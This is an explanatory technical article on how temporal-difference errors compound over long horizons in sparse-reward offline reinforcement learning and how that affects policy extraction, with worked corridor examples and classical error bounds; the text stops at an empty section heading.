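# Compounding temporal-difference error in long-horizon, sparse-reward reinforcement learning, and its effect on the policy

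## Value functions, temporal-difference learning and policy extraction

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns to act from numerical rewards. Many algorithms first learn a value function, which estimates how much future reward the agent can still collect from a given situation, and then use it to derive a policy, a rule for choosing actions. Temporal-difference (TD) learning, a very common way to train a value function, moves each estimate towards the reward just observed plus the current estimate for the next situation. Each estimate is therefore trained partly on another estimate. If reward arrives only at a distant goal, information about it has to pass through hundreds or thousands of these updates to reach the starting point, and small errors can add up along the way. This build-up is called compounding temporal-difference error.

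### States, goals and rewards

At each time step the agent is in a state $s$ (for a robot, its position, joint angles and velocities) and takes an action $a$ (motor commands). The environment then moves it to a next state $s'$. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the rule that picks actions, usually a neural network that outputs a probability distribution over them. The agent tries to maximize the discounted sum of rewards $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, shrinks a reward for every step of delay.

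In a goal-conditioned task, the policy and value functions take a goal $g$ as an additional input, so one policy network $\pi(a \mid s, g)$ can be used for any goal. $V(s,g)$ is the future reward obtainable from state $s$, and $Q(s,a,g)$ is the future reward obtainable after taking action $a$ in that state. An asterisk marks the true optimal version, so $V^*(s,g) = \max_a Q^*(s,a,g)$. The advantage of action $a$ is $Q(s,a,g) - V(s,g)$.

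The reward is sparse: it tells the agent only whether it has reached the goal. Two conventions are in use, and they give the same task very different numbers. Write $d$ for the temporal distance, the smallest number of steps from $s$ to $g$, and assume that actions have predictable results. If the agent gets $-1$ at every step before the goal and 0 there, the best it can do is to pay the penalty $d$ times:

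$$V^*(s,g) = -\left(1 + \gamma + \dots + \gamma^{d-1}\right) = -\frac{1-\gamma^d}{1-\gamma}.$$

If it gets 0 on the way and 1 on arrival, then

$$V^*(s,g) = \gamma^d.$$

The second formula holds only if the agent collects the reward once, so *Transitive RL* (Park, Oberai and colleagues, 2025) has the agent enter an absorbing state at the goal. If the agent could stay at the goal and collect a reward of 1 at every step, the value would be $\gamma^d/(1-\gamma)$.

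Each value is a fixed linear function of the other, so both rank states in the same order, but the choice of reward still matters for training. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) uses the 0-and-1 reward when training values with a classification loss, which needs targets between 0 and 1, and the $-1$-and-0 reward when training them by regression.

### A corridor with the goal 1,000 steps away

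Park, Ghosh and colleagues (2023), in *HIQL*, study a one-dimensional world in which the agent moves one unit left or right at each step, paying $-1$ until it reaches the goal. Put the goal 1,000 steps to the right of the start and this becomes about the simplest long-horizon task there is. The best policy is "go right" everywhere. The values of two positions, one 100 steps from the goal and the other at the start, depend heavily on the discount factor:

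| Discount factor | $-1$ per step, 100 steps away | $-1$ per step, at the start | 1 on arrival, at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | -100 | -1,000 | 1 |
| 0.999 | -95.2 | -632 | 0.37 |
| 0.995 | -78.8 | -199 | 0.0067 |
| 0.99 | -63.4 | -100 | 0.00004 |

With a reward of $-1$ per step, no value can fall below $-1/(1-\gamma)$. At $\gamma = 0.99$ this bound is $-100$ and the start's value is within 0.005 of it, so positions in the first few hundred steps of the corridor all have nearly the same value. At $\gamma = 0.999$ the bound is $-1{,}000$ and the start's value is $-632$. Even then, the values of neighbouring positions differ by less than 1, and a distant goal gives only a weak signal for the next action.

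### Three kinds of training target

Optimal values obey a simple recursion: the value of a state equals the immediate reward plus $\gamma$ times the value of the best next state. One-step TD learning turns this into a training target, with the network's own estimate standing in for the unknown true value:

$$y_t^{(1)} = r(s_t,g) + \gamma \max_{a'} \bar Q(s_{t+1},a',g).$$

The bar marks a slowly updated copy of the network, described below. Training $Q(s_t,a_t,g)$ towards a target that contains an estimate is called bootstrapping. The only target that isn't bootstrapped is the one at the goal, where the episode ends and the target is the known reward.

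An $n$-step target sums $n$ observed rewards from a recorded trajectory before it falls back on an estimate:

$$y_t^{(n)} = \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} \gamma^i r(s_{t+i},g) + \gamma^n \bar V(s_{t+n},g).$$

A Monte Carlo target uses the whole recorded outcome. If the trajectory reaches $g$ at step $j$, then with $-1$ per step

$$y_t^{\text{MC}} = -\frac{1-\gamma^{\,j-t}}{1-\gamma},$$

or just $\gamma^{\,j-t}$ with reward 1 on arrival.

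In the corridor, with $\gamma = 0.999$ and a recorded trajectory that walks straight from the start to the goal, the one-step target for the start is $-1 + 0.999 \times (-631.9)$. Only one unit out of about 632 comes from data, and the rest is estimated. With $n = 50$, the data contribute 48.8 units and the estimate contributes 583.5. The Monte Carlo target comes entirely from data. Bootstrap depth, the number of successive bootstrapped updates between a state and the reward that grounds its value, is about 1,000 for one-step targets, 20 for 50-step targets and zero for Monte Carlo.

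Monte Carlo targets measure what the recorded agent did, which may be far from the best it could have done. Suppose the trajectory wandered and took 1,400 steps to reach a goal 1,000 steps away. Its target for the start is $-754$, and the value function cannot learn from that trajectory that $-632$ was possible. An $n$-step target has the same problem on a smaller scale, because any detour within its $n$ steps is treated as necessary. Long observed returns also vary more from one trajectory to the next, a problem Park and colleagues emphasize in *Transitive RL*. A trajectory that never reaches $g$ provides no Monte Carlo target for $g$, but one-step TD can still learn a value there if another trajectory passes through the same region and goes on to $g$. This is called stitching, and it is the main reason to use bootstrapping despite its drawbacks.

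TD error is the gap between a learned value and its training target, and it can be computed directly during training. Value error is the gap between a learned value and the true optimal value. Because the target is itself an estimate, TD error can be small while value error is large.

### Target networks and relabelled goals

The copy $\bar Q$ is a target network. If the same network supplied both the prediction and the target, every training step would shift the target as well as the prediction, and training could chase itself. The usual remedy is to keep a second set of parameters $\bar\theta$ that trails the trained set $\theta$:

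$$\bar\theta \leftarrow (1-\eta)\,\bar\theta + \eta\,\theta.$$

A common rate is $\eta = 0.005$. If the trained network stopped changing, the target network would close half of the gap in about 138 updates. A target network therefore makes training more stable but slows it, because information about the goal has to pass through the lagging copy at every step of the chain.

Sparse rewards raise another problem, because a dataset of a robot moving about may contain almost no moments when it reached the goal of interest. Hindsight relabelling addresses this by choosing goals after the data is collected. For any recorded step, the algorithm picks some state as the goal and recomputes the reward, which only requires checking whether the goal has been reached. A trajectory that failed to reach one goal can then be used as a successful example of reaching any state it visited.

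*OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for offline goal-reaching, trains its value functions on a mixture of goals. In 20% of cases the goal is the current state, which teaches the network the value of having arrived. In 50% it is a later state of the same trajectory, with the gap drawn from a geometric distribution, and in 30% it is a random state from the whole dataset. The geometric gap has a mean of $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, or 100 steps at $\gamma = 0.99$. A gap of 1,000 or more would turn up about once in 23,000 of these draws, so a goal as distant as the one in the corridor enters training almost entirely as a random state, and the network has to learn its value by bootstrapping. At $\gamma = 0.999$ such gaps would make up 37% of the geometric draws, if the trajectories are long enough to contain them.

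### Why a fixed dataset makes errors harder to correct

Offline reinforcement learning uses a dataset collected beforehand, with no new interaction. This is useful for robots, where trial and error is slow and sometimes dangerous, but it also means that a wrong value can persist.

An agent that learns online and overrates an action will tend to take that action, get a worse result than it estimated, and train on the new evidence. An offline agent gets no such feedback, and the one-step target makes the problem worse because it favours overrated actions. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021) points to the maximum over $a'$ in the target, which selects the highest-rated action even when the dataset never contains that action and the network's output is extrapolation. Suppose the corridor agent could also jump, no recorded trajectory includes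 a jump, and the network rates a jump from the start at $-500$. The true value of the start is $-632$, but the maximum picks $-500$, the update passes it back to neighbouring positions, and the dataset contains no jumps that could correct it.

Implicit Q-learning (IQL), the method which Kostrikov and colleagues propose, avoids evaluating unseen actions during value learning. It replaces the maximum with expectile regression, a lopsided form of least squares. The loss on an error $u$ is

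$$\ell_\kappa^2(u) = \left|\kappa - \mathbb{1}(u<0)\right| u^2,$$

with $\kappa$ between 0.5 and 1. At $\kappa = 0.5$ this is ordinary squared error up to a constant, and the best fit is the mean. At $\kappa = 0.9$ a positive error costs nine times as much as a negative one of the same size, which pushes the fit towards the top of the distribution. IQL trains two networks with it:

$$L_V = \mathbb{E}\left[\ell_\kappa^2\big(\bar Q(s,a,g) - V(s,g)\big)\right], \qquad L_Q = \mathbb{E}\left[\big(r(s,g) + \gamma V(s',g) - Q(s,a,g)\big)^2\right].$$

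Every action in these losses comes from the dataset. Kostrikov and colleagues prove that, as $\kappa$ approaches 1, the fitted value rises to the maximum over the actions the data support.

At practical settings of $\kappa$, $V$ falls short of that maximum by an amount that depends on the data. Suppose the dataset holds two actions in equal numbers at some position, one better than the other. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero puts $V$ a fraction $\kappa$ of the way from the worse value to the better one, so 90% of the way at $\kappa = 0.9$. If only one recorded action in ten is the better one, the same $\kappa$ puts $V$ halfway. OGBench uses 0.9 for its IQL baselines. *From Suboptimal to Optimal* (2026), which still takes its advantage estimates from IQL, gives 0.7 as the typical value.

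$Q$ and $V$ are trained as separate networks because an expectile applied directly to $r + \gamma V(s',g)$ would favour lucky outcomes as well as good actions. The squared loss for $Q$ averages over the random outcomes before the expectile is applied. *HIQL* uses a variant that saves compute by dropping $Q$ and applying the expectile to $r + \gamma \bar V(s',g)$. This variant needs no action labels and is unbiased in deterministic environments, but it overestimates values in stochastic ones.

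IQL removes only one source of error. Its value estimates for recorded actions still contain errors from limited samples and imperfect fitting, and, as Park and colleagues note in *HIQL*, an offline agent cannot correct them by acting and observing the results.

### Three ways to extract a policy

Policy extraction turns a value function into a policy for choosing actions. All offline methods have to balance choosing actions with high estimated values against staying close to the recorded behaviour, because the estimates are unreliable elsewhere. *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) compares three methods that strike this balance differently.

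Advantage-weighted regression (AWR) is imitation with weights. It trains the policy to reproduce recorded actions, and counts each one more heavily the larger its advantage:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\alpha\left(Q(s,a,g)-V(s,g)\right)} \log \pi(a \mid s,g)\right].$$

At $\alpha = 0$ this is behaviour cloning, which copies the dataset. A larger $\alpha$ concentrates the policy on the best recorded actions. The relative weight of two actions depends on $\alpha$ times the difference in their values. At $\alpha = 3$, a difference of 1 gives the better action about 20 times the weight of the other, and a difference of 0.01 gives it 3% more. When there is no $Q$ network, $V(s',g) - V(s,g)$ can replace the advantage.

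The second method, DDPG+BC, combines the deep deterministic policy gradient with behaviour cloning. It adjusts the policy by gradient ascent on $Q$ and adds a penalty for straying from the data:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\left[Q\big(s,\mu^\pi(s,g),g\big) + \alpha \log \pi(a \mid s,g)\right],$$

where $\mu^\pi$ is the policy's mean action and $a$ is the recorded one. With a Gaussian policy of fixed unit variance, as in OGBench, the second term amounts to $-\tfrac{\alpha}{2}$ times the squared distance between the two. Here a larger $\alpha$ means more imitation, the reverse of its role in AWR. The gradient can lead the policy to an action better than any in the dataset, which AWR has no direct means of finding. It also depends on the slope of $Q$ around the recorded actions, so the network has to be right about more than the recorded actions themselves.

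Rejection sampling trains no value-maximising policy at all. An imitation policy $\pi^\beta$ proposes $N$ actions, and the agent takes the one with the highest value:

$$\pi(s,g) = \arg\max_{a_1,\dots,a_N \sim \pi^\beta(\cdot \mid s,g)} Q(s,a_i,g).$$

Only the ranking of the candidates matters, so the scale and slope of $Q$ have no effect. The chosen action can be no better than the best one the imitation policy proposes. If 5% of its proposals are good, at least one of 32 will be good about 81% of the time.

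The scale of $Q$ does matter for the other two. The difference in $Q$ between two actions is $1/(1-\gamma)$ times as large with a reward of $-1$ per step as with a reward of 1 on arrival, a factor of 1,000 at $\gamma = 0.999$. An $\alpha$ that suits one reward convention can therefore be badly wrong for the other, unless the code rescales $Q$ first, as OGBench's DDPG+BC does. With $\alpha$ tuned for each setting, Park and colleagues found that DDPG+BC matched or beat AWR in 15 of 16 combinations of task and value learner. Their later work on long horizons uses DDPG+BC instead of AWR to extract policies from IQL.

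### The OGBench tasks

Much of the evidence on long horizons comes from OGBench, a set of simulated environments with datasets and five test goals per task. The score is the percentage of attempts that reach the goal. In the maze tasks, a point, a four-legged "ant" or a humanoid with 21 controllable joints must walk to a given location. The longest ant maze takes about 1,000 steps, the same as the corridor, and the longest humanoid maze takes about 3,000. In the cube tasks, a robot arm moves and stacks up to four blocks, which takes up to about 400 steps. Park and colleagues added an eight-block version for *Horizon Reduction*. The puzzle tasks are a physical version of the game Lights Out, in which pressing a button toggles its colour and those of its neighbours. The largest grid, four by six, has $2^{24}$ (about 16.8 million) button configurations, and one of its test goals needs 24 presses.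 The datasets record behaviour unrelated to the test goals, in which the robots wander to random places, move random blocks and press random buttons. Some maze datasets contain only short trips, so the agent has to join up to eight of them to cross the maze. The standard datasets hold one to five million steps, and *Horizon Reduction* extends four of the hardest tasks to a billion. OGBench also has versions with one fixed goal, for methods that take no goal as input, and *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026) uses only those versions in its experiments.

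## How small errors add up over many value updates

In the corridor, one-step TD learning connects the start to the goal through a chain of 1,000 updates, and each update can add an error. The size of the total error depends on the discount factor and on whether the individual errors have the same sign.

### The error recursion

Let $s_t$ be the position after $t$ steps of the optimal route, and suppose that training has settled. The learned value $\hat V(s_t)$ then equals its one-step target plus whatever error $\epsilon_t$ that update leaves behind:

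$$\hat V(s_t) = r_t + \gamma \hat V(s_{t+1}) + \epsilon_t.$$

The optimal value satisfies the same equation without the last term. Subtracting one from the other gives a recursion for the value error $e_t = \hat V(s_t) - V^*(s_t)$:

$$e_t = \epsilon_t + \gamma\, e_{t+1}.$$

At the goal the target is the known reward, so $e_{1000} = 0$. Working back to the start,

$$e_0 = \sum_{i=0}^{999} \gamma^i \epsilon_i.$$

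Only the discount factor shrinks errors as they propagate backward, and at $\gamma = 0.999$ it shrinks them slowly. An error made next to the goal still has 37% of its original size when it reaches a start state about 1,000 steps earlier.

If every update overshoots by the same amount $\epsilon$, the error at the start of the corridor is $\epsilon(1-\gamma^{1000})/(1-\gamma)$, or about $632\,\epsilon$. A bias of 0.1, a tenth of one step's penalty, raises the estimated value of the start from $-632$ to $-569$. Each value along the corridor differs from its target by only 0.1, but the value at the start is off by 63.

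Independent errors with mean zero partly cancel. Their variances add, so if each has spread (standard deviation) $\sigma$, the spread at the start is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1-\gamma^{2000}}{1-\gamma^2}} \approx 21\,\sigma.$$

Real errors probably lie between these two cases, because one network outputs all the values and tends to make similar errors at neighbouring positions. If each stretch of 100 positions shares one random error, independent of the other stretches, the spread at the start is about $208\,\sigma$, ten times the spread in the independent case.

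With 50-step targets the chain has only 20 links, and each link discounts the error by $\gamma^{50} \approx 0.95$. The value error at the start becomes:

| Error in each update | One-step targets | 50-step targets |
|---|---|---|
| Constant bias $\epsilon$ | $632\,\epsilon$ | $13\,\epsilon$ |
| Random, shared by stretches of 100 positions | $208\,\sigma$ | $4.3\,\sigma$ |
| Random, independent | $21\,\sigma$ | $3.0\,\sigma$ |

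The comparison favors 50-step targets because it uses the same error per update and leaves out the bias from detours in the recorded data.

A constant bias can also produce large value errors without changing the policy. Adding $\epsilon$ to every update has the same effect as changing the reward from $-1$ to $-1+\epsilon$ per step. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, all the values move a tenth of the way to zero, and positions nearer the goal still have higher values. "Go right" remains the greedy choice (the action with the highest estimated value) until $\epsilon$ reaches 1, even if the value error is several hundred. A much smaller error can reverse the policy if it differs between neighbouring positions.

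### Where the error in one update comes from

*Error Propagation for Approximate Policy and Value Iteration* (Farahmand, Munos and Szepesvári, 2010) gives two reasons why an update misses its exact target. The algorithm has only samples of the environment's behavior, and the family of functions it fits may not contain the exact target. More data reduces the first error, and a larger network can reduce the second.

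The lagging target network adds an error that lasts only while the values are still changing, but in a long chain that can be most of training. Suppose training starts with all values at zero and fits every target exactly, with no generalization between positions. At the usual rate of $\eta = 0.005$, the target network trails by about 200 updates, so information about the goal takes roughly $1{,}000 \times 200 = 200{,}000$ updates to reach the start. After 100,000 updates, positions well beyond 500 steps from the goal all have the same value, about $-394$, so the values there don't indicate which way to go. With 50-step targets, the information would reach the start after about 4,000 updates. A network that generalizes well may be faster, but in a short training run, slow propagation can look like error accumulation.

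The remaining source is the maximum in the Q-learning target, which turns noise into bias. This matters because, by the sums above, noise grows by a factor of about 21 along the corridor, while bias grows by a factor of about 632.

### Overestimation from the maximum

Thrun and Schwartz (1993) worked out the size of this bias in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose that the next state has $m$ equally good actions, and that the network's estimate of each has an independent error, uniformly distributed between $-w$ and $w$. Although each estimate is right on average, the largest is too high on average, because taking the maximum tends to select an action whose error is positive.

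The probability that all $m$ errors fall below $x$ is $\left(\frac{x+w}{2w}\right)^m$. Writing $y = \frac{x+w}{2w}$, the average of the largest error is

$$\int_0^1 (2wy - w)\, m\, y^{m-1}\, dy = w\left(\frac{2m}{m+1} - 1\right) = w\,\frac{m-1}{m+1}.$$

Q-learning's target uses the maximum of the estimated action values, so random errors in those estimates make the target too high on average. If $n$ actions are equally good and their errors are independent and uniform on $[-w, w]$, the maximum is too high by an average of $w(n-1)/(n+1)$. This is $w/3$ for two actions, $2w/3$ for five and $0.82w$ for ten. The target multiplies this error by $\gamma$, which adds a constant upward bias to every update. In a 1,000-step chain with a reward of $-1$ per step, $\gamma = 0.999$, five equally good actions and $w = 1$, the estimated value of the start is about $-211$ instead of $-632$, which is too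 high by about 421.

The bias disappears when one action is so much better than the others that the error ranges don't overlap. The corridor falls between that case and the case of equally good actions. Going right beats going left by 0.74 at the start and by almost 2 next to the goal. With $w = 1$ and fresh noise at every update, the overestimate at the start comes to about 31, compared with 210 if left and right were equally good. It would be about 22 without a feedback loop. Positions far from the goal gather more overestimation than near ones, which shrinks the learned difference between right and left at the start from 0.74 to about 0.54, and a smaller difference makes the maximum more biased.

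Thrun and Schwartz expect nearly the full bias in fine-grained navigation, where many movements lead to about equally good places, and much less in games with only a few good moves. Robot control with continuous motor commands looks more like navigation.

They also asked how accurate the function approximator has to be, using a reward of 1 on arrival. For the greedy policy to work, values generally have to rise along the route to the goal. If every value is correct except the first, which has the overestimate from a single update, learning is likely to fail when that overestimate exceeds the true difference between the first two values, $\gamma^{L-1} - \gamma^L$ for a route of length $L$. The target discounts the overestimate by $\gamma$, so the limit before discounting is $\gamma^{L-2} - \gamma^{L-1}$. This limit is largest at $\gamma = (L-2)/(L-1)$, which for $L = 1{,}000$ is almost exactly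 the corridor's 0.999. Even then, $w$ has to stay below 0.0011 with two actions and 0.00055 with five. With a reward of $-1$ per step, value differences are 1,000 times as large, so the limits are about 1.1 and 0.55.

Thrun and Schwartz's experiment used a simulated robot with five actions, an obstacle and a goal. The best of their function approximators failed completely at discount factors of 0.98 and above. With one of the weaker networks, learned values often exceeded their targets by 10 or more, although no true value could be above 1. Their theory relies on the simplifying assumptions of independent, uniform errors and a deterministic world, and they point out that a real function approximator's errors are generally not independent.

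*Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, 2010) introduced a common remedy for overestimation. The method keeps two estimates and uses one to choose the action and the other to value it, so that a positive error in the first doesn't enter the target. The method can underestimate instead, and this negative bias adds up along the chain by the same formula. *Double Q-learning for Value-based* (2025) still calls overestimation pervasive and describes how bootstrapping makes it persist through training.

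IQL avoids the maximum over unseen actions but doesn't remove the bias entirely, because its expectile loss treats a recorded action that $\bar Q$ overrates the same way as one that is really better.

### Worst-case bounds on the policy's loss

The sums so far describe value error, which matters because it can reduce the reward the policy collects. Classical guarantees bound this loss.

Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, start from a value function that is already close to optimal, off by at most $E$ in every state. Their greedy policy picks the action with the best immediate reward plus discounted next value, and in the basic version it knows the rewards and transition probabilities exactly. Take the state where this policy loses the most, and call the loss $L$. The policy chose its action there because it looked at least as good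 as the optimal one. Each next-state value is off by at most $E$, so the chosen action can be worse by at most $2\gamma E$. Afterwards the policy is in some state where it loses at most $L$ again. Therefore $L \le 2\gamma E + \gamma L$, or

$$L \le \frac{2\gamma E}{1-\gamma}.$$

If the policy picks actions directly from a learned $Q$, the bound is $2E/(1-\gamma)$.

In the corridor at $\gamma = 0.999$, an agent that never reaches the goal gets a return of $-1{,}000$ instead of $-632$, a loss of 368. Any policy with a smaller loss must reach the goal, so the bound guarantees success when $E$ is below 0.18. Checking the corridor's values directly gives a threshold of 0.37, so the bound is too strict by only a factor of two here.

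Singh and Yee warn that a policy can have a small loss in value and still fail at its task. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a policy that never reaches the corridor's goal loses only 0.004 in value, so it can satisfy a very tight bound on the loss while wandering forever.

Approximate value iteration is the closest classical model of TD learning with a network. In each round it recomputes all values from one-step targets and leaves an error of at most $\epsilon$ in every state. The standard result, which appears in the 1996 book by Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis, is that the greedy policy's loss eventually stays below

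$$\frac{2\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\epsilon.$$

Munos (2007), in *Performance Bounds in Lp norm for Approximate Value Iteration*, gives a short proof that the value error settles at or below $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, because each round shrinks the old error by a factor $\gamma$ and adds at most $\epsilon$. Substituting this for $E$ in Singh and Yee's bound gives the second factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$. At $\gamma = 0.999$, the loss can be almost two million times $\epsilon$, and reaching the corridor's goal is guaranteed only if $\epsilon$ is below 0.00018. A constant bias 5,000 times that limit would still leave the greedy policy walking right.

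The bound is tight despite that gap. *On the Use of Non-Stationary Policies for Stationary Infinite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (Scherrer and Lesner, 2012) shows this for value iteration with an example that Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis had used for policy iteration, a related algorithm. The example is a row of states much like the corridor. In every state except the last, the agent can move one step along with no penalty or stay and take a penalty, so it should always move. The errors are the worst possible, with state $k$ getting $-\epsilon$ and state $k+1$ getting $+\epsilon$ in round $k$. The next update carries the underestimate from state $k$ to state $k+1$, where moving now looks bad and staying looks good, and new errors arrive at the pair of states that the old ones have just reached. Eventually the two actions tie in a state where the penalty for staying is almost $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$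 per step. A greedy policy may then stay there forever and take that penalty at every step, which gives the loss its other factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$. With $\epsilon = 0.001$, the loss in the thousandth state is about 1,263.

So the large constant arises only if the errors follow the updates from state to state, with opposite signs on neighbouring states, and the agent repeats the same mistake indefinitely.

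Scherrer and Lesner remove the repetition by having the agent cycle through the greedy policies from all rounds instead of using only the last one. In the example, each of those policies makes its mistake in a different state, so the agent stays once and then moves on. This lowers the bound to $2\gamma\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. *Tight Performance Bounds for Approximate Modified Policy Iteration with Non-Stationary Policies* (2013) extends the tightness results to a family of algorithms that includes value iteration and policy iteration. With deep networks, cycling would require storing and running many of them.

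Convergence helps just as much. Munos notes that if the values stop changing, the greedy policy's loss is at most $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, where $\epsilon$ is the largest remaining gap between a value and its exact one-step target. Each learned value is then within $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$ of the state's true value under both the optimal policy and the greedy policy, so those two true values differ by at most twice that amount.

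| Setting | What has to be small | Factor at $\gamma = 0.999$ | Size that guarantees the corridor's goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and Yee | value error in every state | 1,998 | 0.18 |
| Value iteration, last policy only | error in every round | 1,998,000 | 0.00018 |
| Value iteration, values converged | final gap to the exact target | 2,000 | 0.18 |
| Scherrer and Lesner, cycling policies | error in every round | 1,998 | 0.18 |

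The third row fits the corridor best. A final gap of 0.18 allows a value error of more than 100 at the start, but the greedy policy still reaches the goal because neighbouring positions share most of the accumulated error. Convergence isn't guaranteed, and Munos says only that it sometimes happens in experiments.

### Average error instead of the largest error

All these bounds use the largest error over all states, while training minimizes an average over the dataset, so a network can have a tiny average error and still be badly wrong in a few states. Munos gives an example with a chain of $N$ states, a reward of 1 at both ends, and values approximated by a straight line. The largest error is 0.5 in every round, however long the chain, while the average error is $2/N$, or 0.002 for 1,000 states. The fitted line is flat, so every policy is greedy with respect to it, and the loss is zero if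 ties are broken in favour of the optimal policy. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the largest-error bound on the loss is still 9,900, although no policy can collect more than 100.

Munos therefore proves versions in terms of average error. They keep the factor $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$ and multiply it by a power of a concentration coefficient, which measures how much more often a policy could visit a state than the state appears in the training data. If the data miss a state that some policy can reach, as with the corridor's unrecorded jump, the coefficient is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing.

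The form of the coefficient matters for simulated robots because simulators are largely deterministic. Munos's simplest coefficient is based on the probabilities of single transitions relative to the data distribution. With deterministic transitions and data spread evenly over the states, it equals the number of states, and the average-error bound is no better than the older bound. A second version compares the data distribution with the discounted distribution of states reached by sequences of policies, and it can stay small even in a deterministic environment. Farahmand and colleagues tighten this version by replacing the worst-case ratio between the two distributions with a root-mean-square ratio. If a policy always ends up in a single state of a 1,000-state chain, and the data is spread evenly, this reduces the ratio from 1,000 to about 32.

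An error made $j$ rounds before the end of training counts $\gamma^j$ times as much as one made in the last round, so it makes sense to use more data and computation late in training. At $\gamma = 0.999$, though, an error takes 693 rounds to lose half its weight.

Song, Park and Lee (2026), in *Chunk-Guided Q-Learning*, analyse random errors instead of adversarial ones. If each round adds zero-mean noise with mean square at most $\sigma^2$, the mean squared value error settles at or below $\sigma^2/(1-\gamma^2)$. At $\gamma = 0.999$ this means a typical error of about $22\sigma$, close to the $21\sigma$ from the corridor. However, their theorem requires a linear update, so it doesn't cover targets that take a maximum. With a maximum, the noise no longer averages out, and Thrun and Schwartz's bias returns.

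Errors do less damage in practice than in the worst case because they partly cancel, neighbouring states share them, and they aren't arranged to do harm. Long chains can still cause failure, but the bounds can't predict whether a particular long-horizon task will fail, so someone has to measure it.

### When the horizon matters exponentially, and when it hardly matters

In the error recursion each update passes on the next state's error at a factor of $\gamma$, never more. With function approximation that can fail. Suppose that the data cover some states well and the network has to extrapolate to the next ones, so that an error arrives multiplied by some $\kappa$ greater than 1:

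$$e_t = \epsilon_t + \gamma\kappa\, e_{t+1}.$$

Once $\gamma\kappa$ exceeds 1, the sum grows exponentially with the number of steps. With $\gamma = 0.999$ and $\kappa$ only 1.01, a constant bias reaches about $860{,}000\,\epsilon$ at the start of the corridor instead of $632\,\epsilon$.

Wang, Foster and Kakade proved in 2020 that estimating a given policy's value from offline data can take a number of samples that grows exponentially with the horizon, whatever the algorithm. This holds even when the value function of every policy is exactly linear in a known set of features and the data cover all directions of the feature space well. A network that can represent the correct values and data that look diverse are therefore not enough to prevent the problem.

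Ren, Li and colleagues (2021) prove in *Nearly Horizon-Free Offline Reinforcement Learning* that the error in estimating a policy's value can be almost independent of the horizon. Their result assumes finitely many states and actions, the same dynamics at every time step, and a total reward of at most 1 per episode. Every state-action pair must also make up at least a share $d_m$ of the data. With $K$ recorded episodes, the error is then of order $1/\sqrt{K d_m}$, and the horizon appears only in logarithms. No method can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors. Their error bound for finding a good policy has the same main term plus a smaller one.

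The two results differ mainly in what the data must cover. Wang, Foster and Kakade require coverage of feature directions, so a policy can still visit states where the learner has to extrapolate. Ren and colleagues require coverage of state-action pairs. Their extension to linear features relies on anchor points, a set of well-covered pairs whose transitions can be combined to give those of every other pair. If the combination is a weighted average, with positive weights that add up to 1, errors can't grow as they pass through it, and $\kappa$ stays at or below 1.

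The corridor with a reward of 1 on arrival meets the tabular conditions if the dataset contains both actions at every position. But the amount of data needed still grows with the corridor's length, through $d_m$. Doubling the length doubles the number of state-action pairs, so each pair gets half the share of the data even when coverage is uniform, and the same accuracy takes twice as many episodes. The result also concerns an estimator that counts transitions, builds a model of the environment from them and plans in it. A neural network trained with TD updates on a humanoid's joint angles doesn't satisfy the tabular assumption or, strictly, the coverage assumption. Ren and colleagues' theorem shows that long horizons don't inherently require a lot of data, but it doesn't show that one-step TD learning with a network avoids the error accumulation described by the sums at the beginning of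 this section.

Ren and colleagues mention that some older estimators have exponential variance. This happens because these estimators use only whole trajectories that match the policy. Suppose that the recorded agent goes right half of the time and we want to estimate what "always go right" would earn. Such an estimator needs 1,000 recorded moves to the right in a row, which happens with probability $2^{-1000}$. TD learning can stitch together parts of different trajectories, so it needs only one recorded move to the right at each position.

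### Whether fresh experience removes the errors

Letting the agent act does correct some errors that a fixed dataset leaves in place, such as the overrated jump.

Other errors persist. An agent that underrates a good action won't take it, so it collects no evidence that the action is good. A bias shared by all actions doesn't change what the agent does, so it doesn't change the data either. Thrun and Schwartz's robot learned from its own episodes and still failed at high discount factors.

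In their 2020 work on DisCor, Kumar, Gupta and Levine describe value updates as often lacking "corrective feedback". New data contain the true reward and the true next state, but the rest of the target is still the network's own estimate. If that estimate is wrong, training on more samples of the same transition only fits the network more closely to the wrong target. Errors can only be corrected backwards from the goal, and the agent may rarely visit the states where correction has to start.

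In the corridor, an untrained agent that moves at random, with a wall behind the start, needs about a million steps on average to reach the goal for the first time. Until then, it spends most of its updates on positions whose targets contain no information about the goal. DisCor estimates how much error each target has accumulated and gives less weight to transitions with unreliable targets, so that training concentrates on values it can correct. This changes the order and emphasis of the updates but does not shorten the chain from the goal to the start.

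New experience helps more when its observed rewards replace part of the bootstrapped target. *Q-learning is not yet scalable*, a blog post that follows up the experiments of Park and colleagues on long horizons, argues that policy-gradient methods suffer much less from accumulated bias because they train on new trajectories from the current policy and can estimate values from many observed rewards, without a strict one-step recursion. These estimates have higher variance. The approach works where trajectories are easy to collect, as in board games. The post estimates that collecting as many samples on a physical robot as it takes to post-train a language model would require more than several months, with a person present around the clock to reset the robot. It also suggests that accumulated bias is why people almost never use discount factors above 0.999. At 0.999, the reward at the corridor's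 goal, 1,000 steps away, still clearly affects the value of the starting state.

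## Why a distant goal gives a weak signal for the next action

A value error harms an agent only if it changes which action looks best. At each step the agent compares a few possible next states, so its choice depends on the true difference between their values and the error in that difference. As the goal gets farther away, discounting shrinks the true difference. The error in each value can also grow, but much of that growth cancels when the agent compares neighbouring states.

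### The action gap

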